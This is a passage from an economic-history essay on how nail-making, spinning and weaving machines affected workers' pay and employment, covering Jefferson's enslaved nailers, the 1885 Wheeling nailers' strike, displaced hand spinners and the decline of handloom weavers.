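In *Thomas Jefferson's Farm Book, page 111*, Jefferson estimated what the boys who made his nails would earn him. At the rate they worked that autumn, they would make 8,845 pounds of nails in 290 days, worth £406. The iron would cost £184, leaving a "clear profit" of £222. From this he deducted £13 for George Granger Jr., the enslaved blacksmith who supervised the boys, which left £209 for himself.

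| Jefferson's estimate for one year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales of nails | £406 |
| Iron | £184 |
| Allowance to George Granger Jr. | £13 |
| Wages of the boys | none |
| Left for Jefferson | £209 |

Jefferson's estimate left out the cost of fuel and of the boys' food and clothing, though he noted elsewhere that each fire burned six or seven bushels of coal a day. The true profit was therefore lower. In the estimate, Granger's allowance was 6 per cent of the clear profit, and the boys received nothing. In 1796 Granger earned $42, while the nailery sold more than $2,000 worth of nails.

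Jefferson told a correspondent in July 1795 that the nailery "now provides completely for the maintenance of my family". *Jefferson's Competition in the Nail Selling Business* (Garrett, 2020) dates the nailery's peak profits to that year, which doesn't quite fit Jefferson's later letters. In April 1800 he put the clear profit at £400 to £500 a year from 16 boys, about twice his estimate for 1794 (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to William Short*, Monticello). But these are round figures in private letters, and Jefferson had constant trouble getting customers to pay. *Mulberry Row Nailery* (Monticello, 2012) records that he closed the nailery in 1811 because he could not collect the money.

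The nail-cutting machine made little difference. Martin and Stanton (1988), in *Nail-Cutting Machine*, report that it cost $40 and was probably a pair of shears on a bench, which a worker drove by turning a shaft. It cut only fourpenny nails, a small size. When James Madison asked for some in 1798, the machine was still out of use. In 1801 Jefferson wrote that one worker cut nails while the others hammered them, because his neighbours wanted no other size of cut nail.

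Machines elsewhere may have done more harm to the business. Monticello attributes the business's decline to cheaper imported nails and poor management. Output fell from about a ton a month in 1796 to six tons in all of 1810, and the War of 1812 then cut off the supply of iron rod.

The boys who made nails for Jefferson had never been paid, so none of them lost wages when the trade shrank. Jefferson had used their output to decide what to do with them. The most productive learned skilled trades, and the rest became field hands. Moses Hern and Joseph Fossett became blacksmiths, Barnaby Gillette a barrel maker and Wormley Hughes the head gardener. The gain from their new work went to Jefferson, as the gain from the nails had, even though these changes resembled what economists hope for when a trade declines, which is that workers move into other work.

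### The machine nailers of Wheeling

In 1875 the mills around Wheeling had 37 per cent of the country's nail-making capacity. According to Loveday, they employed about 500 people at busy times in 1860 and 3,500 at the end of 1873. The number of nail machines grew more slowly, from 250 to 625, so many of the new jobs were probably in the furnaces and rolling mills that the firms had added.

A Wheeling nailer looked after at least four machines. He adjusted them, sharpened the blades and checked the nails, while a feeder at each machine pushed in the strip of iron. The company paid the nailer by the keg, and he passed on two-fifths of each machine's earnings to its feeder. The rate for tenpenny nails, the standard size, was 21 cents a keg when a keg sold for $2 to $3, and more when the price was higher. This scale did not change between 1875 and 1885.

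A former nailer called Glass, who later became chairman of the Wheeling Steel Corporation, recalled earning $12 to $20 a day in the late 1870s after paying his helpers. Loveday accepts this and reports that other accounts support it, but such earnings are hard to reconcile with his own production figures. In the early 1870s a Wheeling machine made about 1,600 kegs a year. At 21 cents a keg, four machines would have brought in about $1,340 a year. After the feeders' share, the nailer would have had about $800 left, or just over $3 a day for 250 days' work. Rates varied with the size of nail, and some nailers may have run more than four machines, so Glass could have earned what he remembered, but his income was probably not typical. Nailers did live well, though. In 1875 a feeder complained that they owned some of the finest houses in the city.

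Before the Civil War, skilled workers had founded and run many of the mills. Afterwards, a firm needed its own blast furnace to compete. A furnace cost nearly $200,000, and merchants with money and ties to banks took control. They managed from account books that recorded what each keg cost in iron, coal and wages.

High profits in the early 1880s attracted too many competitors. The number of nail machines in the country rose by 43 per cent between 1883 and 1885, and prices fell. At one Wheeling firm, the Belmont, labour costs rose from 36 per cent of the total in 1880 to 43 per cent in 1884. Mills in the East paid about 30 per cent less for many jobs, so the Wheeling owners set out to cut wages.

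### Steel and the strike of 1885

The owners began with the boilers, the workers who turned pig iron into wrought iron. There were up to 900 of them, and their union repeatedly asked for more pay. A firm that made its nails from Bessemer steel did not need them. Loveday found no one at the time who argued that steel made better nails, and concludes that the owners adopted it only to save on labour. At the Belmont, the cost of labour fell from about a dollar a keg in 1884, the last full year of wrought iron, to 56 cents in 1886.

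Boilers and nailers belonged to the same union, and together they might have slowed the change. In 1884 the boilers persuaded the union to demand 10 per cent more for cutting nails from steel, which was harder on the machines. The nailers supported the demand at first and then dropped it. Loveday believes that in return two firms had promised not to back the feeders' claim for a larger share of the nailers' earnings. His evidence for a bargain is circumstantial, but the nailers did have a quarrel with the feeders, whose strike they had broken in 1875 by buying automatic feeding machines. After dropping the demand, the nailers left the union and spent the early months of 1885 organising one of their own.

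In May 1885 the owners cut the nailers' rate from 21 to 17 cents a keg, and took off a further quarter for self-feeding machines. The nailers went on strike on 1 June. The nailers had recently stopped training feeders to do their job, and the feeders wanted the training to resume. In July the owners announced that feeders could take over the nailers' machines unless the nailers gave in, and one nailer joked that this would beat any circus.

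Feeders started running machines at one mill on 26 July and soon learned to sharpen the blades, which people had thought was the hardest part of the job. In September about forty strikers fought a two-hour gun battle at a mill in Martins Ferry, across the river from Wheeling, but failed to stop the work. By mid-January 1886, 1,157 machines in the region were running at the owners' rate and 606 at the old one. The strike ended in June with a rate of 17 cents, and the mills had to take nailers back only if machines were free. Some nailers shared a machine and its earnings. Others had already left for mills in the East or in California.

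The Wheeling nailers lost their position in 1885 because the owners gave the same machines to people who had worked beside them for years and would accept less. A new technology, the wire nail, then largely replaced the cut nails they made. Hardware dealers had run out of cut nails during the strike, and many tried wire nails instead. Production of cut nails fell from 8.2 million kegs in 1886 to 2.1 million in 1897, while that of wire nails rose from about half a million to 9 million. Loveday considers the strike the main reason that buyers first accepted wire nails. The strike probably only hastened the change, since wire nails were cheaper anyway.

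### Ownership, other work and unions

Black Country nailers owned their hammers and bellows, but those tools were worth little once a machine could do the job. The Wheeling nailers owned a more useful asset, the automatic feeders, until they sold them to the mills in the early 1880s. The mill owners then controlled the workers who fed the nail machines by threatening to install more automatic feeders. A large shareholding in the mills would have protected the nailers better, because the firms stayed in business after the cut nail declined. Several moved into steel tubes and tinplate, and one of them, the LaBelle, made a profit of almost $300,000 when it sold its tinplate works in 1898. Some skilled workers held shares, but most of them held only a few.

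Only some workers could get other work. A man in Stourbridge could work in a mine while his wife stayed at the forge. A Wheeling nailer could take his skill to another state, but only while people there still bought cut nails. The three workforces differed in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered, but in all three the people with the fewest choices gained least from the change.

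Unions helped when employers could not easily find other workers. The Black Country nailers were too scattered and too poor to hold out for long, and the Wheeling nailers had made enemies of the people best able to replace them. In Lye, women who might once have made nails at home worked together in the hollow-ware factories. The iron-plate workers' union admitted them from 1897, and by 1912 two-thirds of them belonged to a union. That year they went on strike and won a large pay rise, which Hopkins believes would have been unthinkable for women nailers.

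## Spinning machines and the end of hand spinning

Spinning employed more than ten times as many people as Black Country nail making, and machines took it over sooner. Between the mid-1760s and 1779, James Hargreaves, Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton each built a machine that spun many threads at once. Each machine had to do what the spinner's fingers did to the roving, the loose rope of cleaned fibres that she made into thread.

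### How each machine made yarn

At the wheel, the spinner pinched the roving about six inches from the spindle. She turned the wheel with her right hand and drew her left hand back half a yard, which stretched the roving while the spindle twisted it. A few more turns finished the twist. Then she wound the thread onto the spindle and began again.

Hargreaves's jenny performed this cycle on several threads at once. One wheel turned a row of spindles, eight on the first machine, and a wooden clasp replaced the finger and thumb. The spinner turned the wheel with one hand and pulled back the clasp with the other, which stretched all the rovings together. As she pushed the clasp forward, the spindles wound up the finished thread. The yarn was soft and worked as weft, but it broke too easily to serve as warp.

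Arkwright's water frame spun continuously, with no back-and-forth movement. The roving passed through several pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the pair before, which drew the cotton out longer and thinner. A revolving arm on the spindle, called a flyer, then twisted the thread and wound it onto a bobbin. The machine made yarn strong enough for warp, and the worker only had to supply rovings and join broken threads.

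Crompton's mule combined the two methods. Rollers drew the roving out part of the way. Meanwhile, a carriage holding the spindles moved away from the rollers, stretching the thread further as the spindles twisted it. The spindles wound up the thread as the carriage rolled back. The yarn could be both fine and strong.

A small jenny suited a cottage because it was cheap and worked by hand. The water frame was heavy and ran continuously, so it needed a water wheel, and its owners had to build mills beside rivers. But builders soon enlarged the jenny to 80 spindles and more, and employers moved it into workshops, where they could watch the work. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Wages at the Wheel*, call the jenny's time in the home "very short lived". They also argue that Hargreaves's original design suited children better than adults. Ogden, a contemporary, wrote that adults disliked the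 awkward posture and were surprised to see children of nine to twelve manage the machine with ease. Trials at a science museum in the 1970s also found that an adult had to bend double to work it.

### Hours of work for 100 pounds of cotton

According to one much-quoted set of estimates, hand spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. The mule of 1780 cut this to 2,000 hours, and by about 1795 power-assisted mules, on which water or steam helped move the carriage, had cut it to about 300.

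The first figure is for hand spinners in India, who spent some 500 hours on each pound of very fine yarn for muslin. British cottagers mostly spun coarse yarn, which took far less time. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, estimates that a pound of coarse cotton yarn took just over two twelve-hour days, including cleaning and carding (combing the fibres straight), or about 2,500 hours for 100 pounds. Humphries and Schneider adopt a rate for cotton of two and a half pounds per six-day week. At that rate, and with twelve-hour days, the spinning alone would have taken about 2,900 hours for 100 pounds.

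The drop from 50,000 hours to 300 is therefore a fair measure of the mule's gain on fine yarn, which British manufacturers wanted so that they could copy Indian cloth. It greatly exaggerates the mule's advantage over a British spinner doing her usual work. A drop from 2,500 hours to 300 is roughly an eightfold improvement. The real gain on coarse yarn was larger, because the mule also spun coarse yarn faster than fine, and spinning machines kept improving after 1795. Schneider estimates that productivity rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

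### Whether high wages explain the machines

Economic historians disagree about why inventors built these machines in Britain, and why in the 1760s. Allen argues that it was because British labour was unusually expensive compared with machinery and fuel. A labour-saving machine is worth buying only if it saves more in wages than it costs.

*The Spinning Jenny* (Allen 2011) gives the example of a woman who spins a pound of coarse cotton a day at her wheel, 100 days a year. A jenny most likely tripled her output, so she could spin the same amount in 33 days. Allen assumes that a full day's spinning earned 8 pence in the middle of the century, which makes the 67 days she saves worth a little over £2 a year. Where women earned half as much, the saving would be half as large, but a jenny would cost nearly the same. On these figures, it paid to install a jenny in England but not in France.

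Three other economists, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, objected that a woman with a jenny would spin more yarn rather than work fewer days, and that the machine would then have been profitable in France too. Allen accepted that this assumption was more realistic and redid the calculation. After including carding and the other steps that the jenny did not speed up, he again found that it was profitable only in England.

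In his series, a spinner's pay for a full day rose from just over 2 pence in 1589 to 8 pence in 1750 and 12 pence in the early 1770s. If that is right, hand spinning became much more expensive just as the machines appeared.

Humphries and Schneider tested Allen's account of spinners' pay against about 2,500 records of their earnings, most of them from the accounts of merchants, workhouses and charities. They found that the great majority of spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day, and that pay did not jump before the jenny. Allen's figures came mainly from pamphleteers and travellers, who in Humphries and Schneider's data consistently report higher pay than the account books do. Some of these writers were arguing a case. George Wansey, a Wiltshire clothier, complained in 1760 that spinners' wages had risen and that he would make much less money that year, but his papers show that his profit rose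 from £521 in 1759 to £630.

Allen replied that he had never thought the average spinner earned 8 pence a day. He had assumed that she worked 40 per cent of full time, which gives 3.2 pence a day and agrees with the account books. He argued that pay per hour is what matters to the buyer of a machine, and almost none of the records show how many hours a spinner worked. He also objected that many records came from spinning schools and poor relief, where people were learning to spin or were too unproductive to support themselves. The larger sets of records include only one commercial business, a shop at Newbury in 1628–30, where spinners spun an average of more than ten pounds a week.

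According to Humphries and Schneider, the Newbury shop made inferior yarn for the edges of cloth and paid no more than 2 pence a pound for it. They also doubt that women this poor would have turned down work. They think spinners worked long days whenever a merchant had fibre to give out and the farms had no work for them, and did other things the rest of the year. Married women produced almost as much as single women, which would be surprising if wives were fitting their spinning around a household. Allen replied that single women may have worked part-time too.

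### How fast a woman could spin cotton

Both sides turned to other sources to settle how much a spinner produced in a full day. Richard Guest wrote in his 1823 history of the cotton trade that spinning a pound of weft cost 9 pence in 1760. Allen divided this by a female servant's daily earnings, including her keep, and concluded that a pound took 1.09 days to spin. Humphries and Schneider pointed to another passage in Guest, where a weaver uses 12 pounds of weft in 14 days and needs three adults to prepare and spin it. If one and a half or two of the three were spinning, each spinner made about half a pound a day.

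Allen's second source was *Hand and Machine Labor*, the American report of the 1890s, which gives 1.15 days to spin a pound of cotton by hand. Humphries and Schneider doubt that Carroll Wright's agents could still find anyone who had hand-spun cotton for a living. If they did, the spinner may have used an improved American wheel that was a third to a half faster than British ones.

Jefferson's Farm Book records that the enslaved women who spun at Monticello averaged 19 ounces of linen yarn a day, 15 of wool and only 8 of cotton, working all the hours of daylight. Allen sets these figures aside as planning estimates or the claims of equipment makers. Humphries and Schneider suspect that Jefferson timed the women over a short period and multiplied the result to get a daily figure. If so, the women could not have kept up 8 ounces of cotton a day for long.

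| Evidence | Cotton yarn per spinner in a full day |
|---|---|
| Guest's prices, as Allen reads them | 0.92 lb |
| *Hand and Machine Labor* | 0.87 lb |
| Guest's weaving times, as Humphries and Schneider read them | 0.43–0.57 lb |
| Jefferson's Farm Book | 0.5 lb |
| Humphries and Schneider's own estimate from spinning records | 0.42 lb |

None of this evidence is strong, but the disagreement barely changes the estimated cost of spinning a pound of yarn. Merchants paid by the pound, so, as Humphries and Schneider remark, a master would not have cared whether a pound took a spinner one day or two. In Allen's account, she earns 8 pence for a full day and makes a pound of yarn, which comes to 8 pence a pound. In Humphries and Schneider's, she earns perhaps 3½ pence and makes 0.42 pounds, which comes to just over 8 pence a pound.

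He would have cared whether the price per pound was rising. Humphries and Schneider collected 2,187 piece rates and found no significant trend over time, after allowing for the fibre, the kind of worker and the kind of source. They also noticed that Allen had left the 12-pence figure out of his reply without explaining why. The figure probably comes from a single remark by the agricultural writer Arthur Young in 1771, and without it Allen's own series is flat from 1750 to 1779. The first version of the dataset contains 703 daily wages for the 1750s but only 26 for the 1760s, so it could have missed a short rise just before the jenny, but the evidence is still against Allen on timing.

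His comparison between countries may still be right. It depends only on a gap between British and French costs, which could have existed for a long time without growing. Testing it would require collecting records of what French spinners were actually paid, as Humphries and Schneider have done for Britain.

### Why pay stayed low while the trade grew

Humphries and Schneider think that merchants who needed more yarn recruited spinners more widely, where one would expect them to have bid up the price of spinning. John Hart, a sailcloth maker in Warrington, employed about 8,000 spinners in 1756 and paid 30 people to take flax out to them in various parts of the country. Merchants also imported yarn from Ireland and had it spun in workhouses, charity schools and prisons. In 1765 a prisoner at Chelmsford complained that he had to spin for 4 pence a day.

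Spinners had little power to bargain with the merchants. In Suffolk, the yarn makers met once a year at a wool hall and fixed the rates. Allen doubts that such power was widespread, citing Witney in Oxfordshire, where he counts 60 to 80 blanket makers competing for, by his calculation, 16,800 spinners. But the local history that Humphries and Schneider consulted puts all the industry's workers at around 5,000, including part-timers. From 1711 the masters also had a chartered company through which they could act together.

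On the other side, Allen argues that low pay was a reason not to buy a jenny. The jenny saved women's labour, and the cheaper that labour was, the less a buyer gained. This is hard to answer if the machine made the same yarn with the same sort of worker, but Humphries and Schneider reply that both the yarn and the workers changed. The jenny narrowed the gap between what a woman and a child could spin, and children were paid even less. Later machines made more even yarn and finer cotton than British spinners had managed by hand. A manufacturer who wanted that yarn might buy a machine even where hand spinning was cheap.

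The two sides agree on what happened to the spinners afterwards. Allen calls them the first example of mass technological unemployment and considers the loss of their income a major cause of rural poverty in the late eighteenth century.

### How many spinners there were

Nobody counted spinners at the time, so historians have to estimate their number. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) describes one method, which is to divide the amount of wool, flax and cotton available in Britain in a year by the amount one spinner could process. At two and a half pounds a week for 50 weeks, a spinner processed 125 pounds a year, so every million pounds of fibre needed 8,000 spinners. Under the old assumption of a pound a day, the same amount would have needed only 3,300. Allen's typical spinner made about 100 pounds a year, which implies 10,000 spinners, so his view of spinners' hours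 does not reduce the number who stood to lose work.

Estimates of the number of spinners vary widely. In 2018, Humphries and Schneider thought that Britain might have needed more than 500,000 by 1750 if they all worked full-time. An earlier calculation by Schneider, which they cite, gave 1.18 to 1.38 million for the 1770s, which would be about 13 to 16 per cent of the population. Schneider's 2026 article in *Past and Present* estimates about 700,000 around 1770, or 8 per cent. He describes this as more conservative than the work of the historian Craig Muldrew, whose research suggests about 10 per cent for England. Even on the lowest of these figures, spinning was the largest manufacturing occupation in the country.

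### Women's work in 1770 and 1834

Britain had no unemployment statistics in this period, so Schneider collected descriptions of work for women in particular places from more than 200 written sources. The three largest sources are Young's accounts of his tours of England around 1770, a survey of the poor that Frederick Eden published in 1797, and the answers that parishes gave to a royal commission on poor relief in 1834.

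In Young's time women could find work almost everywhere, and more than half of the places he described had spinning. Eden found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. By 1834, however, 34 per cent of the 1,563 parishes that replied reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. Nineteen per cent said work was seasonal, and some of these also called it scarce or irregular.

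The parishes that replied in 1834 were mostly not the places Young had visited, so the contrast could partly reflect the difference in places. Schneider therefore compared the places that appear in both sources. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, though in one it was scarce or irregular, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. In 1834 none of them reported any spinning. Half had little or only irregular work for women, and more than a fifth had only seasonal work. This is what we would expect if spinning had filled the months when farms did not need women, and nothing had replaced it.

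The comparison shows that women's work became scarcer in the same places, but other things had changed there too. Grain-growing districts, for example, needed fewer farm workers. The best evidence that the loss of spinning was to blame is that a number of parishes mentioned it without being asked by the commission. An earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the first effects on women and households to the 1780s, but Eden saw little sign of a shortage of work in 1797. His survey covered fewer places than Young's, and machines took over wool and flax later than cotton, so in much of the country the worst shortages probably came after his survey.

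A parish's answer also describes the parish as a whole, so "little work" might mean ten idle women or two hundred. The sources do not show how long any of them went without work. A modern labour survey would ask individuals whether they had a job and whether they were looking for one. Without such a survey, Schneider can only compare the totals before and after. In the 1851 census, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. He concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find some other kind of work. Some of them certainly did, but nobody knows how many.

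### Why so few people noticed

Spinners worked at home across most of the country and usually combined spinning with housework and seasonal farm work. Few had a formal occupation. When the work stopped, a married woman became a wife at home rather than an unemployed spinner, and her family absorbed the loss. Some later historians took this for a choice, arguing that women preferred housework or leisure to paid work. Schneider adds that economic historians rarely tried to measure the loss, because they had no ready-made figures and did not think to use written descriptions systematically.

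Free choice is hard to accept as a general explanation, because so many parishes reported in their 1834 answers that women had too little work. Humphries and Schneider suggest that the family with a single male earner began partly because women lacked work, before most men earned enough to support a family. Such families often needed parish relief. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning is also an important reason women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

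Mechanisation created new jobs, and factory spinners in the 1790s probably earned about twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century. But there were far fewer of these jobs, and the early mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire. Mill owners wanted many women and children and few men, so a family that moved there might gain the mother's wage but lose the father's. Many owners took orphans from the workhouses instead.

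Far more of the new work was in weaving. Cheap factory yarn had to be woven, so demand for handloom weavers rose sharply from the 1780s, as Allen describes, and raised their earnings. Most of those jobs went to men in the textile districts of the North. A farm labourer's wife in Suffolk who had spun wool through the winter gained nothing from them except, eventually, cheaper cloth.

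## The power loom and the fall in handloom weavers' pay

The weaving boom that followed the spinning machines lasted about twenty years. At its height, around 1800, many handloom weavers in the cotton trade earned more than 20 shillings a week. By the early 1830s many earned 5 or 6 shillings for longer hours. Most of this fall came before the power loom was common, although the loom did end the trade and people usually blame it for the lower pay.

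### What the machine did

On a power loom, an engine raised the warp threads, sent the shuttle across and pushed each new thread into place. The worker only had to join broken threads and put in more weft when the shuttle ran out. Edmund Cartwright spent a fortune trying to make his loom profitable, but it kept running when a thread broke, and someone had to stop it repeatedly to paste the next stretch of warp. In 1803 and 1804 William Radcliffe, a Stockport manufacturer, and his mechanic Thomas Johnson patented ways of pasting the warp before it went onto the loom. They also patented a device that drew the finished cloth forward automatically. Other inventors made looms that stopped when the weft broke.

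Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, quote the historian David Landes on the effect of these changes. In the 1800s a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s it could do up to 7½ times as much, so a boy who minded two could replace as many as fifteen weavers. In 1835 the MP John Maxwell told the Commons that the machine did four times a weaver's work, according to the official record, Hansard's *hand loom weavers*. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* puts the output of one power loom above that of 10 to 20 handweavers, but this figure may really be for a worker who minded two looms.

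John Kennedy, who wrote a history of the cotton trade in 1819, thought it was still doubtful whether the power loom's saving in labour covered the cost of the machinery and power. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, some factory cloth cost slightly more than hand-woven cloth, but the factory could deliver an order on time. A merchant who sent yarn out to villages could not tell within two or three weeks when the cloth would come back. Factory cloth was also more even, and some manufacturers falsely stamped "power-loom" on hand-woven cloth.

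The power loom suited plain cloth best. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that as late as 1840 it was doubtful whether some fabrics would ever be woven on one. Bolton, which specialised in finer goods, still had 7,000 to 8,000 handloom weavers in 1834, and only 733 people working on power looms.

### The boom

British imports of raw cotton more than quadrupled between 1781 and 1791, and weavers ran short of room for their looms. Radcliffe recalled that when the old loom shops were full, people put looms in lumber rooms, barns and cart-houses, and then built new cottages with loom shops attached. He called the years from 1788 to 1803 the golden age of the trade. Some weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weavers of muslin, a fine, light cotton, wore top boots and ruffled shirts to deliver their work.

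Weavers of fustian, a heavy, coarse cloth, did not share in this. In 1793 Rowbottom, a diarist in Oldham, wrote that they could hardly earn enough for the necessities of life. Coarse weaving took little skill, and anyone who failed at finer work could fall back on it.

Bythell's *The Handloom Weavers* (1969) describes the trade as easy to enter, because people could learn it quickly, do it at home and start with little money. The cotton trade had about 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788, 164,000 in 1801 and 240,000 in 1820. Some of them had once been spinners.

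### How far pay fell

In 1910 the statistician George Henry Wood published the fullest series of weavers' earnings. The table combines his figures, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, with estimates of the number of power looms.

| Year | Handloom weaver's weekly pay | Cotton factory worker's weekly pay | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 pence | 121 pence | 184,000 | very few |
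| 1813 | – | – | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 99 pence | 124 pence | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 75 pence | about 120 pence | 240,000 | 55,500 (in 1829) |

Handloom weavers earned twice as much as factory workers in 1806, but a fifth less than them in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson's preferred index shows consumer prices rising by about 10 per cent between the early 1800s and the early to mid-1820s, so the weavers' real wages fell slightly more than the table shows.

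Individual weavers' earnings varied widely around Wood's averages. At piece rates, a weaver's income depended on speed, skill, the kind of cloth and how much yarn the merchant gave out. Piece rates are well documented, but output per weaver is not. Weavers worked longer as rates fell, and by the 1830s people spoke of 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Weekly earnings therefore fell less than piece rates, and earnings per hour fell more than weekly earnings. Government commissioners who investigated the trade from 1839 found that weavers doing the most skilled work still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week.

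A parliamentary select committee of 1835 expressed the fall in pounds of food.

| Years | Weekly pay | Food it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26 shillings and 8 pence | 281 lb |
| 1804–11 | 20 shillings | 238 lb |
| 1811–18 | 14 shillings and 7 pence | 131 lb |
| 1818–25 | 8 shillings and 9 pence | 103 lb |
| 1825–32 | 6 shillings and 4 pence | 83 lb |

The first weekly wage would have bought 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat. The figure of 281 pounds is the average of these four amounts, which is what a weaver would have brought home by spending a quarter of the wage on each food. Potatoes would have made up nearly three-quarters of that weight, so the measure depends heavily on their price. According to Hansard, Maxwell misstated the figure in the Commons, saying that the wage bought 281 pounds of flour, nearly three times the true amount. He also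 attributed the figures to a single witness, a weaver whom he called very intelligent.

The committee's wage figures agree closely with Wood's, but this is weaker support than it seems because Wood took much of his information from the same parliamentary inquiries. The inquiries began with petitions from weavers who wanted help and so had a reason to describe their position at its worst. MPs disagreed over this evidence. According to Hansard, one said that wages had risen by 10 to 12 per cent and the distress had nearly passed, and another replied that an informant had badly misled him. Even if the rise was real, it would have added only seven or eight pence to a wage of 5 shillings and 6 pence.

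Local figures allow a further, limited check on the petitions. In January 1833 a visitor to 246 weaving families in Padiham, Lancashire, found nearly everyone who could work in full employment. According to the petition in Hansard, their wages averaged 1 shilling and 9 pence a head per week, or about 10 shillings for an average family. In Wood's figures for the nearby town of Colne, a family of six earned 12 shillings a week that year, down from 52 in 1814. Historians have found the same decline in letters from magistrates and informants, some of whom had no sympathy for the weavers. The size of the fall is uncertain, but nobody seriously disputes that it was very large.

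### Whether the power loom caused it

Pay began to fall before power looms could have had much effect. According to figures given to a parliamentary committee in 1808, the average price for weaving a piece of cloth fell from £5 in September 1802 to £2 5s in March 1808. The few factories with power looms were then struggling to make money. *The Industrial Revolution* likewise points out that the power loom was still at an early stage when misery led to a great weavers' strike in 1813.

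If a machine takes work away from a trade, we would expect both pay and the number of workers to fall. Between 1806 and 1820 weavers' pay fell by 59 per cent while their number rose by 30 per cent, which suggests that pay fell because people were entering the trade faster than demand for them grew. Bythell warns that the early employment figures are poor, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse this pattern.

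Anyone who could get yarn on credit could set up as a small manufacturer and employ weavers. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a witness named Ainsworth, who told the committee of 1808 what happened around Bolton. Newcomers sold cloth for less than it had cost them, and three to five of them might go bankrupt in a year. Established manufacturers had to match the newcomers' prices, so they cut wages.

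Spinning machines did contribute to this early fall. Their cheap yarn had created the boom, which drew in more people than the trade could support at the old rates. Growth in demand also slowed. Imports of raw cotton rose by two-thirds in the 1790s but by only about 40 per cent in the following decade, when war disrupted trade.

The 1835 committee gave five causes for the weavers' distress: machinery, wartime taxes, changes to the currency that made those taxes heavier, exports of British yarn to foreign weavers, and competition among manufacturers who were making low profits. Taxes and the currency can't explain much of the fall in weavers' pay, because they affected everyone. Cotton factory workers lived through the same war, taxes and slumps, yet their money wages hardly changed, while the weavers' wages fell by more than half. The comparison isn't perfect, because machines helped keep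 up factory workers' pay by making them more productive. But general hardship would not explain so large a difference between the two groups.

Trade shocks help explain when the cuts came. Near Colne, a weaving family's earnings fell from 52 shillings a week in 1814 to 27 in 1816, as the wars with France ended and a slump followed. The commissioners found that employers made the deepest cuts in 1816, 1817, 1826 and 1829. Employers did not fully restore rates in good years.

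By 1820 power looms did a larger share of cotton weaving than their number suggests. If each of the 14,150 machines did the work of 7½ weavers, together they replaced the work of 106,000, or about three-tenths of all cotton weaving. That is an upper limit, since the ratio comes from the best machines of a few years later. At Maxwell's ratio of four, the share would be about a fifth. For 1813, the same calculation gives a share of 8 per cent at most. Acemoglu and Johnson's averages imply that a handloom weaver earned about 165 pence a week in 1815, so roughly half of the fall in pay between 1806 and 1820 had happened by then. The power loom could have caused a good part of the rest.

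Acemoglu and Johnson treat the weavers as a clear case of automation reducing the demand for labour. They also cite the historian E. H. Hunt, who wrote that effective mechanisation after 1820 "most decisively forced down wages". Wood's figures fit this account poorly, because pay fell by 141 pence between 1806 and 1820 but by only 24 pence in the 1820s, when the number of power looms roughly quadrupled.

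In the 1820s the power loom kept handloom weavers' pay from recovering. At Colne, family earnings fell from 19 shillings in 1825 to 12 in the slump of 1826, rose briefly to between 14 and 15, and were back at 12 by 1832. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, which strongly favours the weavers, estimates that between half and three-quarters of them had too little work or none during that slump. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration from the United Kingdom reported, in a text now reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*, that the cotton trade had at first grown quickly enough to absorb nearly everyone the power loom displaced. Demand then fell while the machines were making cloth easier to produce, and the committee saw little hope that a revival of trade would bring the weavers' work back.

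The threat of machinery may also have held pay down. Maxwell argued that when higher food prices pushed wages up, manufacturers brought in machines to avoid paying the higher wages. If so, a weaver could not ask for much more than the cost of weaving the same cloth in a factory, even in a town with no power looms. No one has measured this effect. It is plausible for plain cloth from the late 1810s onwards, but it can't explain the fall in pay before 1808, when power looms were no cheaper to use than handlooms.

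Weavers' pay also affected the development and spread of the power loom. Allen argues that the high earnings of the 1790s made the loom worth developing, because each hour of labour it saved was expensive. Inventors could therefore bring even a fairly inefficient loom into use, and later improvements made the weavers' skill almost worthless. The same reasoning suggests that falling pay slowed the loom's spread. By 1819, when Kennedy doubted that power looms were profitable, hand weaving had become very cheap.

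From the 1830s the pattern changed to what we would expect when a machine replaces people. Pay stayed low and the number of handloom weavers fell, to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862.

### Why weavers stayed

Landes blamed the slow decline on "the obstinacy and tenacity of men" who would not give up their independence for better-paid factory work, but there were also few factory jobs to take until the 1820s. Between 1806 and 1820 cotton mills added about 36,000 jobs, most in spinning, while the number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000. Only about 11,000 people worked in weaving factories in 1820. Nearly all the first power-loom weavers were women, helped by children. In 1824 the only men these factories usually employed were the dressers, who pasted the warps.

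The Emigration Committee found that most other trades were already full. Maxwell said that farming had too many workers, and that trade unions kept weavers out for fear of lowering everyone's wages. Wages elsewhere had hardly risen, so there was no booming industry to draw weavers away.

Some weavers could have switched to weaving linen after a few days' practice, and whole villages did. Others couldn't afford to lose a few days' earnings, or to spend the 20 shillings it cost to refit a loom. Many weavers in the countryside also rented a few acres at a high rent, which they paid from their weaving income. The Emigration Committee thought the fall in pay hit these families hardest.

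A family could also share the work at home. Small children wound bobbins, older ones looked for faults in the cloth or worked another loom, and the mother wove between household tasks. If the father left for a job elsewhere, the family lost his weaving and perhaps the use of the loom shop. Children who went to the mill brought in wages, and Rowbottom noted in the 1820s that factory work was now best for a poor family. Many households presumably combined weaving at home with work outside it.

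### What wages leave out

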